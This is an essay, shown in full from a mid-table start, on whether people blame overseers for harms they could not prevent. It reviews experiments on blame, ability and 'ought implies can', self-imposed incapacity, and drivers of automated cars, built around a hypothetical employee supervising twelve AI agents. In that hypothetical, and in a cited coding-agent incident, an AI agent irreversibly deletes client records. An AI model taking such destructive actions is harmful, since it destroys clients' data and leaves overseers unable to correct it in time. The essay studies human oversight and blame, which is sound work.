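| Free will in general | Comparison with other bad behaviour | | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Free will in general | Free-will questions mixed in with others | | 0.04 |

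If ratings follow bell curves and the groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen person who read about the wrongdoing gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 64% of the time. The figure is 57% for a correlation of 0.13 and 53% for 0.05, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The reply's best point about the failed replications is in the last row of the table. Monroe and Ysidron had mixed the questions about free will with three other sets of questions. Studies that did this found hardly any effect, while shorter and more immediate measures gave correlations of 0.09 to 0.28. Clark and colleagues also found the effect in eight studies where participants had rated the immoral behaviour as violating norms no more than the behaviour in the comparison group did. In the 2019 preprint they wrote that norm violation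 therefore "cannot account for these effects". *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), the published version, is more careful and calls the evidence "not dispositive".

The third row is the most worrying for judgments of an overseer. A story about a robbery differs from a neutral story in many ways besides the wish to punish, and when researchers compared one bad act with another, most of the effect disappeared. Clark and colleagues can answer, perhaps rightly, that their theory predicts this, since both bad acts make people want to punish and leave little difference to detect. But people judging the employee will always be judging someone who was overseeing the work when a client lost its records. The question is whether some further reason to dislike her makes them think she was more able to prevent the loss. Comparing two bad cases is closer to that than comparing a bad case with an ordinary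 day.

### Free will and a nine-second deletion

Much of this argument concerns belief in free will, which hardly matters to the employee's case. Whatever people believe about it, they can look at the logs and see that ten minutes would have been enough time to press stop and that nine seconds was not. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that general beliefs about free will did not influence moral judgements, while judgements about a particular person's choice did. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022), a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, reports compatible results. Researchers can weaken people's belief in free will, but the meta-analysis found no evidence that doing so has further consequences.

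Judgements about a wrongdoer's own free will are more relevant, and both sides agree that these tend to rise. But they aren't judgements about whether the wrongdoer could have prevented the harm. Someone who says that the employee acted freely may be thinking only of her choice to read another agent's output. The captain and the doctor also acted on purpose, whereas the employee let something happen without knowing it, so their cases are evidence about hers only by analogy.

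Research on outcomes comes closer to addressing this question. According to Kupfer et al., Kneer and Machery (2019) found that people blame more for severe harms partly because they infer more negligence from them. Kupfer et al. call such reasoning from outcomes to mental states "backwards inference". An observer who infers from a client's loss that the overseer was careless has already assumed that the overseer could have taken more care.

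### When new facts arrive

If wanting to blame someone distorts how people treat evidence, facts that clear her should move them less than facts that count against her. Monroe and Malle (2019) tested this in six experiments, reported in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame*. Participants judged a person after learning of a bad event, then received new information, such as whether the person could have prevented it, and judged again. Damaging information raised their blame about as much as mitigating information lowered it, and stronger information produced bigger changes. The pattern held when participants had to do a second mental task at the same time. But biases appeared in the last experiment, in which people judged members of another social group.

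These results are good evidence that beliefs about capacity can raise or lower blame, and they count against a version of the culpable control model in which people stick to their first reaction. They are weaker evidence about whether blame distorts perceived capacity, because the researchers told participants whether the harm was preventable. That left no ambiguous evidence of the kind Alicke expects people to distort.

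Some later work finds a bias in the other direction. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) report a "positivity bias" in how people update moral judgements, and explain it partly by how far the new information leads people to attribute what happened to outside causes. The number of agents the firm assigned to the employee is one such cause, so an observer who learns of it late may revise his view of her quite readily if he believes it.

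### When blame is evidence of ability

People can also infer ability from blame without being biased. An outsider may hear that a firm blamed an overseer for a loss but know nothing about her workload. If firms seldom blame people for what they could not help, the blame gives him reason to think she could have prevented the loss. He is treating the firm's verdict like a doctor's diagnosis, as evidence of facts he can't check.

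Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. It says that

P(could | blamed) = P(blamed | could) × P(could) ÷ P(blamed),

where P(could | blamed) is the probability that an overseer could have prevented the harm, given that her firm blamed her. Take 1,000 overseers who each failed to prevent a harm, and suppose that 200 of them could have prevented it. These numbers are invented, as are the ones that follow. Before he hears about any blame, the outsider should put the chance that a given overseer could have prevented the harm at 20%.

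Now suppose that the firms investigate carefully. They blame 60% of the overseers who could have prevented the harm, which is 120 people, and mistakenly blame 5% of those who could not, which is 40 people. Of the 160 people blamed, 120 could have prevented the harm, so the outsider should raise his estimate that a blamed overseer could have prevented it from 20% to 75%. Firms that blame overseers routinely might instead blame 90% of those who could have prevented the harm and 80% of those who could not.

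| | Careful firms | Firms that blame routinely |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed, and could have prevented the harm | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Blamed, but could not have prevented it | 40 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Chance that a blamed overseer could have prevented it | 75% | 22% |
| Chance that an overseer who escaped blame could have prevented it | 10% | 11% |

Careful firms are twelve times as likely to blame a capable overseer as an incapable one (60% against 5%). For firms that blame routinely, the ratio is only 1.125, so their blame should raise an outsider's estimate that the overseer was capable only from 20% to 22%. If he mistakes such a firm for a careful one, he will raise it to 75%. Being cleared is informative with both kinds of firm. An overseer cleared even by a firm that blames routinely probably couldn't have prevented the harm.

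Repetition makes the mistake worse. Suppose a trade newspaper also blames the overseer, but only because the firm did. An outsider who treats the two verdicts as independent, and both sources as careful, will multiply the odds by twelve a second time and reach 97%, even though the newspaper added no new evidence. The same thing can happen inside a company when a director hears from a manager, who heard from the client, and nobody has checked the logs.

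This kind of inference is reasonable only for someone who lacks the facts and relies on someone else's judgement. An observer's own anger at the employee is no evidence about what she could do, and once he has seen proof that nobody could have stopped the deletion, the firm's opinion shouldn't matter to him. So this inference can't explain the results about the captain and the doctor, because participants read the circumstances themselves and heard nobody else's verdict.

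An experiment could separate reasonable inference from the distortion that Alicke describes. All participants would learn that a firm had blamed an overseer. Some would be told that the firm blames whoever was on duty after every incident, and others that it blames people only after checking what they could have done. People who reason well should treat blame from the first kind of firm as much weaker evidence that she could have stopped the deletion. Another group would also see the timings, which prove that she could not have stopped it. If blame still made those participants think that she could have, reasonable inference would not explain their belief.

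## Blame for an incapacity the person brought on

Suppose the employee had asked for all twelve agents a month before the deletion, although she knew from experience that she could keep up with only four. The logs would still show that she couldn't have stopped the deletion in nine seconds. But that wouldn't settle whether she is to blame, because she helped create the situation in which she could do nothing. Her incapacity would be self-imposed, meaning that it resulted from her own earlier choice.

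### A lunch, a train and a film

Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, ran three experiments about promises that a man can no longer keep. The first had 79 participants, according to Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016). In the story, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, he leaves at 11:30 and his car breaks down fifteen minutes later. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to have lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to get there by noon.

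Participants read both versions in random order. After each, they rated how much they agreed that at 11:45 it is "still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon", from −50 (completely disagree) to 50 (completely agree). Henne and colleagues report that 68% disagreed when Adams's car had broken down, while 60% agreed when he had stayed at home on purpose.

The 60% is only weak evidence of a majority, because it amounts to about 47 people, and if opinion were evenly split, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in nine. The evidence for a difference between the versions is much stronger. At most 32% can have agreed in the breakdown version that Adams ought to come, so at least 28% of participants must have agreed only when he had caused the delay himself.

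The second experiment, which Cohen describes in detail, had 195 participants and only a blameless version. Adams promises to join Brown, a chief executive, on the noon train and advise him on a decision that will settle the future of Brown's company. Adams sets out at 11:30, but his car breaks down on the way. The story takes place before mobile phones, so he can't send word. On the same scale, agreement averaged −33.01 for the statement that Adams can keep his promise and −15.48 for the statement that he is to blame for not keeping it. People who blamed him more tended to agree more that he ought to keep it, but their ratings of his ability were not correlated with "ought". After Chituc and colleagues removed 29 people who had said that he could keep the promise, "ought" was strongly correlated with blame and still not with ability.

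The lack of a correlation with ability is weak evidence, because two ratings can't correlate if one of them hardly varies. Everyone left in that last analysis had rated Adams's ability at or below the midpoint, so those ratings had less room to vary than the blame ratings did. The remaining differences in rated ability may reflect little more than how people use a scale.

Cohen makes a different objection, that anyone who blamed Adams must have misread the story, since the breakdown was unexpected. But Adams needed thirty minutes to reach the train and left exactly thirty minutes before it. A careful reader could think that a trusted adviser with so much at stake should have allowed more time, and so blame Adams for something he did before he lost the ability to keep his promise.

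The third experiment used the cinema story that Kyle Thompson later used in his interviews. This time Brown makes the promise, to meet Adams for a film at six. The trip takes fifteen minutes by car or thirty by bicycle, and the cinema admits nobody after the film has started. In the version where he is at fault, he decides at 5:45 that he doesn't want to go, and waits five minutes so that he can't arrive on time. In the other version, his car breaks down at 5:50. According to Buckwalter, participants strongly disagreed in both cases that he could still make it. They tended to agree that he ought to make it, and that he was to blame, only when he had made himself late. The pattern disappeared when Chituc and colleagues tested versions in which Brown had no promise to keep and merely wanted to do something, which suggests that participants had a moral "ought" in mind in the main story.

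At 5:30 in the breakdown version, Brown considers cycling, which would have got him there just in time, but decides that it is too cold. So he made an avoidable choice in this version too, but people tended to excuse him, presumably because he had no reason to expect the car to fail. It seems that a choice which happens to lead to inability is not enough for blame.

Chituc and colleagues conclude that judgements of blame influence judgements of obligation. But they varied Brown's conduct, which could have affected each rating separately. His conduct was also extreme, since he made himself unable on purpose by waiting, whereas an overseer who takes on twelve agents usually hopes to cope with them.

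### Why Walter kept his duty and Adams lost it

Buckwalter and Turri found that people think a duty remains even when someone can't fulfill it and nobody is at fault. This is hard to reconcile with the answers about Adams's breakdown. Adams and the man in Buckwalter and Turri's study had both made a promise and lost the means to keep it while on the road, but the researchers asked about them very differently.

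| | Walter's car accident | Adams's breakdown before lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of four statements that combine duty and ability | Rate one statement from −50 to 50 |
| Word for the duty | "obligated" | "ought" |
| Time of the duty | Not stated | "still true" at 11:45 |
| Versions each person read | One | Both |
| Main result | 80% said he was obligated but unable | 68% denied that he ought to come |

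The most important difference is probably the time at which people judged the obligation. When Kurthy and colleagues asked whether Walter was *still* obligated after the accident, most people said no, which matches the result for Adams. Reading both versions of Adams's story may have added to the effect, because they differ mainly in whether he is at fault, and participants who notice this may feel that their answers should differ too. The seriousness of the outcome is a less likely explanation, since Buckwalter and Turri got similar answers about a missed lift from the airport and a drowning child.

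Excuse validation could also have lowered the ratings for the breakdown. Participants in the first experiment rated only what Adams ought to do, so those who wanted to excuse him could do so only through that rating. In the cinema experiment, participants could also deny that Brown was to blame, yet they still tended to deny that he ought to arrive on time. So a wish to excuse can't be the whole explanation, unless it affects judgments of what someone ought to do even when people can excuse him by denying blame.

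Even with the word "still" in the statement, a majority said that Adams ought to come when he had stayed at home on purpose. Cohen describes a study by Michael Hannon that looked into what such people mean. Of Hannon's participants, 70% agreed with the statement. When asked to choose the best description of their view, 58% of those who had agreed chose the one saying that Adams ought to have met Brown because he should have left earlier. That leaves at most 29% of all participants who may have meant that he was obliged at 11:45 to do the impossible. The comparison was not neutral, though, because the other description said outright that Adams "is obligated to do what is now impossible", which sounds absurd enough to put people off.

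The cinema statements were less precise about time, since the one about ability began "At 5:50" but the one about what Brown ought to do gave no time. Thompson says in the comments under *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* that people changed their answers once he asked about a specific moment. He adds in his summary, *Intentional Inaction, Blame, and Obligation*, that their use of "ought" depended on how much control they thought Brown had over both his past and present actions.

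John Turri replied in the same comments that Thompson's participants switched between uses of "ought" during the interviews, from describing a duty to encouraging or blaming someone, so their second thoughts don't show what they first meant. He may be right, but either way, people who hear that a man made himself unable to do something soon start talking about what he should have done beforehand.

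Sometimes people don't accept that the person was unable to act. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”*, had 1,070 people read about someone who stays seated on a full train when a passenger on crutches boards. In some versions the seated person is asleep. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, either the statement that the seated person can give up the seat or the statement that the person ought to. When the sleeper was a man called Alex, the median rating was 5 for both statements. When the sleeper was "you", the medians were 5 for "can" and 6 for "ought".

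Kissinger-Knox and colleagues take this as evidence that people assign duties to those who can't meet them. However, a median of 5 for "can" means that at least half the participants agreed that the sleeper was able to give up the seat, so the study hardly tests that claim. It may be more relevant to overseers, because the sleeper, like the employee who didn't know about the deletion, is unable to act because he doesn't know that he needs to. If people count him as able, they may count her as able too.

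### Tracing the failure to an earlier choice

Philosophers call looking back in this way tracing. If someone could not avoid a failure when it happened, but only because of an earlier choice she could have avoided, blame for the failure can rest on that choice. The usual example is a drunk driver. His reactions are too slow to save the pedestrian in front of him, but he was sober when he started drinking with his car outside. Lawyers call the same idea *actio libera in causa*, an action that is free in its cause. They use a variant, *omissio libera in causa*, for failures to act, such as that of a signalman who drinks himself to sleep before a train is due. An overseer's failure is also usually a failure to act.

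Tracing helps to repair "blame implies can". Cohen points out that the principle has to specify *when* the person was able to act. A lifeguard may be to blame now for not saving a child who drowned an hour ago, though he can't save the child now. Requiring the ability at the moment of the failure would fix this example but would excuse the drunk driver. With tracing, the principle can require that the person either could have prevented the harm or could earlier have avoided becoming unable to prevent it. The employee who volunteered for twelve agents meets this requirement, so blaming her is consistent with the principle even though she was helpless during the nine seconds.

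The employee can be to blame even if she no longer had the duty. Cohen reads Henne and colleagues as suggesting that someone keeps an obligation if they are to blame for losing the ability to meet it. He objects that, on this view, a retired governor who lost the chance to sign a bill twenty years ago through his own fault would still be obliged to sign it. That is hard to believe, though people could reasonably still blame him. Similarly, the employee's duty to stop the deletion may have lapsed once she could no longer stop it. She would then be to blame because she broke an earlier duty not to take on work she knew she couldn't do.

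*Counterexamples to ought implies can* sets out a related puzzle by the philosopher Julia Driver, in which three claims can't all be true: promising to do something always creates an obligation to do it, people can do whatever they are obliged to do, and people sometimes make promises they can't keep. Suppose the employee promised her manager that she would catch every dangerous action by twelve agents. Someone who keeps "ought implies can" has to say that this promise never bound her, which seems to excuse her for promising too much. Tracing still allows people to blame her, because she could have declined to make the promise.

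Tracing blame back to an earlier choice is easy to overuse, since almost any inability goes back to some choice, even the choice of a career. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Manuel Vargas (2005) argued that defenders of tracing normally require that the person could have foreseen the later harm when she made the choice, but that in many cases where we want to blame someone, she couldn't have. One of his examples is Jeff, a manager who is callous when he tells employees that they have lost their jobs. His callousness is a habit from his teens, when he set out to become a jerk because jerks seemed to do better with girls. A boy of fifteen can't foresee how he will lay people off in middle age, so if Jeff is to blame for his callousness, it must be for some other reason.

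John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini (2009) replied in *The Truth about Tracing* that it is enough that Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, even if he didn't foresee that particular meeting. The disagreement is therefore about how precisely someone has to foresee a harm before we can trace it to her choice.

Their reply works better for an overloaded overseer than for Jeff. Suppose the twelve agents are equally likely to fail suddenly, nothing shows beforehand which one will, and she can read only one agent's output at a time. When one fails, she has at best one chance in twelve of looking at it. Her chance of catching two failures in a row is at most 1/12 × 1/12, or one in 144. When she takes the work on, she can foresee that she will almost certainly miss something, even if she can't foresee which agent will delete which client's records.

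This assumes that she knows sudden, harmful failures are possible. She may reasonably believe that every deletion needs someone's approval, or that a backup would make any deletion harmless. Jer Crane, for example, said he hadn't known where Railway kept PocketOS's backups. Anyone who blames the loss of PocketOS's data on his decision to use a coding agent has to show that he should have found this out. Vargas's objection is strongest when nobody in Crane's position would have thought to check.

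Even where the harm was foreseeable, it isn't obvious how much blame the earlier choice can justify. Two overseers might accept the same impossible workload, and only one of them lose a client's records. If they are to blame only for accepting the workload, they are equally to blame. Defenders of tracing also want to justify blame for the loss, so they have to accept that luck can make one overseer to blame for much more than the other.

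### When accepting the load is blameworthy

An oversight load is the review work that a role demands in a given time, compared with the time the overseer has. If tracing is sound, an overseer is to blame for a failure that an impossible load made unavoidable when three conditions hold:

- she knew, or should have known, that the load was impossible;
- she could have declined it at a cost that she could reasonably bear;
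- she did not warn anyone who could have reduced it.

These conditions come from the argument, and none of the experiments above varied any of them for an overworked employee.

What someone should have known depends on her experience and on what the firm told her. An employee who has supervised agents for a year can estimate how many she can watch, while a new one has to rely on her manager's estimate. Loads also tend to grow gradually. If a firm starts an employee with three agents and adds one every fortnight, she may never decide to accept twelve, and her later failure may not be traceable to any single choice. It would be fairer to complain that she noticed she was falling behind and carried on without saying anything.

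The condition about cost corresponds to the word "free" in the maxim. Giving up a bonus is a bearable cost, but losing the income that pays the rent may not be. A formal right to refuse extra agents would greatly reduce what she could lose by refusing. How much she should be willing to lose also depends on what could go wrong, because it is reasonable to expect someone to risk more to protect patients' lives than to protect a client's bookings.

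A warning matters because it gives the firm the facts and a chance to act on them. It has to be specific and reach someone with authority over the overseer's workload. A manager who hears only "It's been busy" would not learn that nobody is reading the output of eight agents. Even a proper warning doesn't always clear the overseer of blame. If the manager ignores it and strangers' safety is at stake, the overseer may have to tell someone else or stop work.

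Someone could also object that her accepting made no difference, because the firm might otherwise have given the same twelve agents to a colleague or let them run unsupervised. In the experiment about the collapsing bridge, participants saw the cab driver as less of a cause when the couple would have died anyway, and people might view the employee the same way. But by accepting, she also let the firm and its clients believe that somebody was checking the agents' work, which is a separate wrong even if the records would have disappeared whatever she did.

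### Three overseers with the same twelve agents

Ruth, Dana and Mei each supervise twelve agents, and each misses the same nine-second deletion. Ruth can keep up with only four, but she asked for twelve to earn a bonus and assured her manager that she could handle them. Dana was supervising four when the firm gave her eight more. She wrote to her manager that she couldn't check them, but he told her to take them or quit, and she couldn't afford to quit. Mei agreed to twelve because her manager told her that eight of them could only read data and needed no watching, but all twelve could delete it.

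| | Did she know that the load was impossible? | Could she have declined at bearable cost? | Did she warn anyone? | Blame under the three conditions | Closest judgement that researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No | Substantial | People tend to blame Brown when he makes himself late on purpose |
| Dana | Yes | No | Yes | Little or none | People see Josh as less of a cause if he warned Sarah about the brakes |
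| Mei | No | Yes, but she had no reason to | No, for the same reason | None at first | People tend to excuse Brown when his car breaks down |

Brown's case only partly predicts how people will judge Ruth. He wanted to miss the film, while she took a risk for money and hoped that nothing would happen. People usually treat recklessness as less bad than sabotage, but a client's records matter more than a film. People will probably blame her. It is much less certain that they will say she ought to have stopped the deletion, since many people meant only that Adams should have left earlier. Similarly, people blamed the mountaineer more when he had broken his own legs, but they were no readier to say that he "must" join the expedition.

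Dana's case resembles an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, which *Counterexamples to ought implies can* quotes. A man thinks he should pick up broken glass from a path where children walk barefoot, and some of the children tie him to a tree. Stocker thinks the man can fairly complain that the children stopped him from doing his duty. Dana can make the same complaint about her firm without having failed in her duty, and it places the fault with the people who took away her means of doing it.

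Observers might side with her, but this is an inference, because the result about Josh concerns causation. Her warning could also count against her as proof that she knew about the danger. An observer who hears only that she "took on twelve agents" will have no reason to distinguish her from Ruth. People make a similar assumption about supervisors of automated vehicles when they say the drivers chose the role.

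How much Mei is to blame can change over time. If the deletion happened on her first day, when she had good reason to trust her manager, the blame for her overload would belong to him. But suppose the logs show after a week that one of the supposedly harmless agents is deleting temporary files. From then on she should know that she has more to watch than she can manage, and she can say so with little trouble. If she keeps quiet for another month, her case becomes much more like Ruth's, although she never asked for the load and her manager is still to blame for misleading her.

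## Blame for people who supervise automation and cannot step in

A driver who lets a partially automated car steer itself is also an overseer, because she has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Much of the research on people who supervise machines is about drivers like her. Unlike Walter after his accident, she isn't injured and the steering wheel is in front of her. But after a long period of watching the car drive itself well, she may be unable to understand an emergency in time to step in.

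### The driver who had stopped watching

Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested whether observers make allowances for this. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online, and each read one of five stories. In all five, Robyn's car has driven itself successfully for a long time. Then something sudden happens on the road, and the car signals her to take over. She fails to, and it crashes. In one story Robyn had been paying attention. In the other four she had been distracted for seconds or minutes, by either the entertainment system or her own thoughts.

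Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn was of the situation and whether she could take control successfully. They then used the same scale to rate how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident.

Participants recognized that distraction made Robyn less able to take control, but they did not clearly hold her less responsible as a result. They rated her awareness about 31 points lower when she was distracted, and for every 10 points of awareness she lost, they rated her ability to take control about 4.5 points lower. Together, these figures imply that distraction lowered her perceived ability by about 14 points. The estimated effect of ability on responsibility was 0.07, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23, so a driver rated 10 points less able was rated less than one point less responsible, and the true effect could be zero. Participants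 did not shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer either, and rated both far less responsible than Robyn, whatever she had been doing.

Even at the upper end of the interval, a 14-point drop in Robyn's ability would lower her responsibility by only about 3 points. Observers may therefore have held her slightly less responsible, but they did not reduce her responsibility in step with her ability. Unlike Walter's story, none of the stories about Robyn said outright that she was unable to act, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a driver they knew to be helpless.

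A bigger difficulty is that distraction makes a driver less able to act and is also a fault. After allowing for the ratings of awareness and ability, Beckers and colleagues estimated that distraction raised Robyn's responsibility by about 10 points (99% interval 0.33 to 21.50). An observer who cares strongly about capacity could still refuse to excuse Robyn if her own neglect made her unable to act, as people refuse to excuse Brown when he makes himself late for the film. To separate the two, a researcher would need to make Robyn unable to act without making her neglectful. For example, she could watch the road in every story but get ten seconds' warning from the car in one and half a second in another.

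The stories about mind wandering are closer to a case where the overseer could not step in, because nobody decides to let her mind wander. Participants held Robyn about as responsible as when she was using the entertainment system; the difference was about 4 points, and the interval included zero. This seems harsh, but participants gave similar arguments in both cases, and Beckers and colleagues leave open whether they properly considered the cause of the distraction. Someone who thinks staying alert takes only effort will see mind wandering as another kind of neglect.

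Participants also explained their ratings, mostly by citing what Robyn had agreed to do. They said that she was supposed to supervise the car and not get distracted, that she had chosen to buy or drive it, and that the manual told her what to expect. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held her less responsible. Participants who criticised the car's design gave more responsibility to the manufacturer and less to Robyn.

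The argument that Robyn chose her role is a form of tracing, and it depends on what she could have foreseen at the time. Research on automation shows that supervising a machine for long periods erodes people's awareness, and that even highly trained pilots struggle to maintain it, but Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants this. Few would have learned it from experience, since 201 of the 250 never or rarely drove a partially automated car. If they believed that any careful driver could stay alert for an hour, they would naturally see Robyn's distraction as avoidable carelessness. A researcher could test this by giving half the participants a paragraph about the research before they judged her.

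Beckers and colleagues conclude that there is a "culpability gap", in which drivers get most of the blame although they may have had little ability to change the outcome. They compare the ratings with Flemisch and others' proposed standard that a driver's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the car. The comparison is rough, because a score of 60 for ability and one of 60 for responsibility don't measure the same thing.

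The ratings are also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately kept the broad meaning of "responsible". A participant who rated Robyn's responsibility at 90 out of 100 may have meant that watching the road was her job, which would be true even if she couldn't have prevented the crash. So some of the apparent blame may be agreement that she had this duty.

### A control that exists but is no use

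Unlike Robyn, who was distracted, the employee with a dozen agents was doing her job, and her stop button was an override in name only. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that the mere existence of such a control increases blame. They argue that this happens even when people lack the time or ability to use it.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 people in Norway read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that is safer than human drivers. The car swerves into traffic by mistake, and both drivers are badly hurt. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode, but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The second group condemned the owner more, on questions about moral responsibility, criticism, punishment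 and anger. The researchers got the same result from people who owned cars that could partly drive themselves.

They then set the story in other kinds of work. A robot surgeon mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour and the patient dies, an AI radiologist misses an early cancer, and a stock-picking program puts a widow's whole fortune into a company that goes bankrupt hours later. In each case, participants blamed the human more if the system had a manual mode.

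People also want this control. Another 97 participants, all American, chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10% more. Most wanted the override, although in the story, the car drove better than people do.

Arnestad and colleagues examined two explanations for why a manual mode increases blame, in an experiment with 454 Americans who read about an autonomous car that injures a child. One is perceived causation, because a manual mode makes the person in the car seem to have more to do with the accident. The other is counterfactual cognition, or imagining how events could have gone differently. If the car has a steering wheel, it is easy to imagine that a human driver would have seen the child, but without one the only obvious alternative is to have stayed out of the car. The manual mode increased both perceived causation and counterfactual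 thinking, and both were associated with more blame. It increased blame even when participants read that the AI was less likely to make a mistake than a person. According to the researchers, participants seemed to think that the human could have done better at that moment.

If that is right, many of these participants overestimated what he could have done, so their verdict is consistent with "blame implies can". But the survey can't show which judgement came first, and participants who already blamed the human might have used the manual mode to explain why.

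The manual mode in these stories also gave the owner both a choice before the journey about who should drive and a control that he might have used during the emergency. Observers could blame him for the earlier choice without believing that he had time to grab the wheel. Martin and Cushman's results fit this explanation, since people wanted more punishment for a doctor who had chosen the treatment that failed than for one who had no alternative. The employee may not have chosen to use agents at all. If the owner's choice produced most of the extra blame, the stop button should add less to her blame than the manual mode added to his.

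A researcher could measure the effect of the button alone by leaving the choice of automation out of the story and varying whether the employee has a button and how long the deletion takes.

| Stop button | Length of the deletion | Could she have stopped it? | Blame if observers judge what she could do | Blame if observers judge by the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nine seconds | No | Little | Little |
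| No | Ten minutes | No | Little | Little |
| Yes | Nine seconds | No | Little | More |
| Yes | Ten minutes | Yes | More | More |

The third row matters most. If people who read it blamed the employee more than people who read the first row, even though both groups knew she could not have stopped the deletion, the nominal override would be increasing blame without making her seem more able to prevent the harm. If the difference appeared only among people who hadn't understood the timing, better information would remove it.

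### Whether the manufacturer escapes

A manual mode does not seem to make the user the main culprit in Arnestad and colleagues' stories. According to Dinerstein, participants held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human in every setting, though less so when there was a manual mode. But this comparison concerns liability for damages, and people might think a company should pay for the victims' treatment while being angry at the owner.

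By contrast, participants rated Robyn far more responsible than her car's manufacturer. The difference in wording may explain part of this, but the two drivers also had different duties. Robyn had agreed to supervise a car that needed supervision, while the car of 2035 was fully autonomous and its owner could reasonably have read a book. The employee is closer to Robyn because she also has a duty to watch. She has a control that looks usable as well, and observers may hold each against her.

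Earlier research also suggests that when people assign blame, they give a lot of weight to whether a control was present. In work that Beckers and colleagues review, people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver had no switch, pedals or steering wheel. McManus and Rutchick (2019) found that people blamed the owner of an autonomous car who could have overridden it about as much as they blamed someone driving an ordinary car.

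However, people hold users of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than ordinary taxi passengers, even when neither can control the vehicle. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports this result for both owners of fully automated cars and passengers in driverless taxis, across seven experiments with 2,668 people. Participants judged identical accidents that injured a pedestrian. The pattern was the same in China and South Korea, and whether or not the user was in the car at the time.

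Zhai and colleagues found that perceived control did not explain the difference. Participants expected the users of driverless cars to foresee what might happen. That expectation makes some sense for an owner, who had time to consider the risks before buying the car. It makes less sense for someone who hails a robotaxi, since a passenger in an ordinary taxi can also foresee that drivers sometimes crash. Another possible reason for the difference is that an ordinary taxi has a human driver to blame. With a robotaxi, observers looking for a person to blame may settle on whoever ordered the ride.

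If foreseeability matters this much, evidence that the employee could not have stopped the deletion may not fully protect her from blame. An observer can accept it and still say that anyone who works with AI agents knows they sometimes delete things. But in the Path Model, foreseeing a kind of accident is not enough for blame, and neither the taxi passenger nor the employee could do anything once the accident had begun.

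### When the human and the machine both fail

In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry's white trailer against a bright sky, and the man in the car died. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian when the back-up driver braked too late. The official investigation did not find Tesla at fault, and a prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges. Press coverage focused on the people in the cars. Rumours spread that the man in the Tesla had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it. CNN reported in 2020 that the Uber back-up driver had been charged over the pedestrian's death.

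Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested whether this pattern was a coincidence. They told participants about cars in which either a human or a machine drove, while the other monitored the driver and was supposed to correct any error. The driver stayed on a course that would kill a pedestrian, and the monitor failed to swerve.

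Across five studies, participants gave the human more blame than the machine, but the size of the difference varied a great deal.

| Study | What participants read | Participants | Extra blame for the human (on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short story | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short story | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Short story in which the car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
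| 4 | Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper article, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion, and it found a difference of about 1 to 4 points, allowing for its margin of error. A gap that small would hardly matter to any one driver. The first two studies, which used ordinary online samples, suggest much more bias than the general population seems to have.

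Awad and colleagues attribute the gap to how people judge the machine. When the machine was the only driver, the average rating of its blame and causal role was 75.6. When a human monitored it and also failed, its rating fell to 59.5, although it had made the same mistake. The researchers worry that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. Across the five studies, people didn't consistently blame the human less for monitoring than for driving.

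None of this shows that people blame an overseer who could not have acted, because the monitor in these stories could have swerved into the next lane and killed nobody. Beckers and colleagues described the driver as distracted, partly because earlier stories had said that the driver "decided to not intervene". On almost any theory, someone deserves blame for deciding not to save a pedestrian they could have saved. The danger for overseers is that people who hear about a real crash will picture an alert person who does nothing.

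People do not generally blame machines less than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 participants six stories about a car with only one driver, human or machine, and participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. In *Who's to Blame? Blame Attribution in Autonomous Human-Machine Interactions*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied harms to which a human and a machine both contributed while acting independently. Across three experiments with 628 participants, blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on which of them was human. People may therefore have blamed machines less in Awad and colleagues' studies because the human and the machine shared control.

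Franklin and colleagues also found that participants blamed both kinds of drivers less for mistakes in complex situations than in simple ones. So people do make allowances for difficulty, at least when it comes from road conditions they can picture. It is much harder to picture the difficulty of regaining awareness after an hour of supervision. This might explain why complexity lowered blame for these drivers but reduced awareness did not lower it for Robyn.

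### Supervisors of people

An older experiment separated a supervisor's rank from her power. In *Assigning vicarious responsibility*, Shultz, Jaggi and Schleifer (1987) asked when people hold someone responsible for damage that somebody else caused. They tested three conditions: that she ranks above the person who caused the damage, that she can control whether that person causes it, and that she is better able to compensate the victim.

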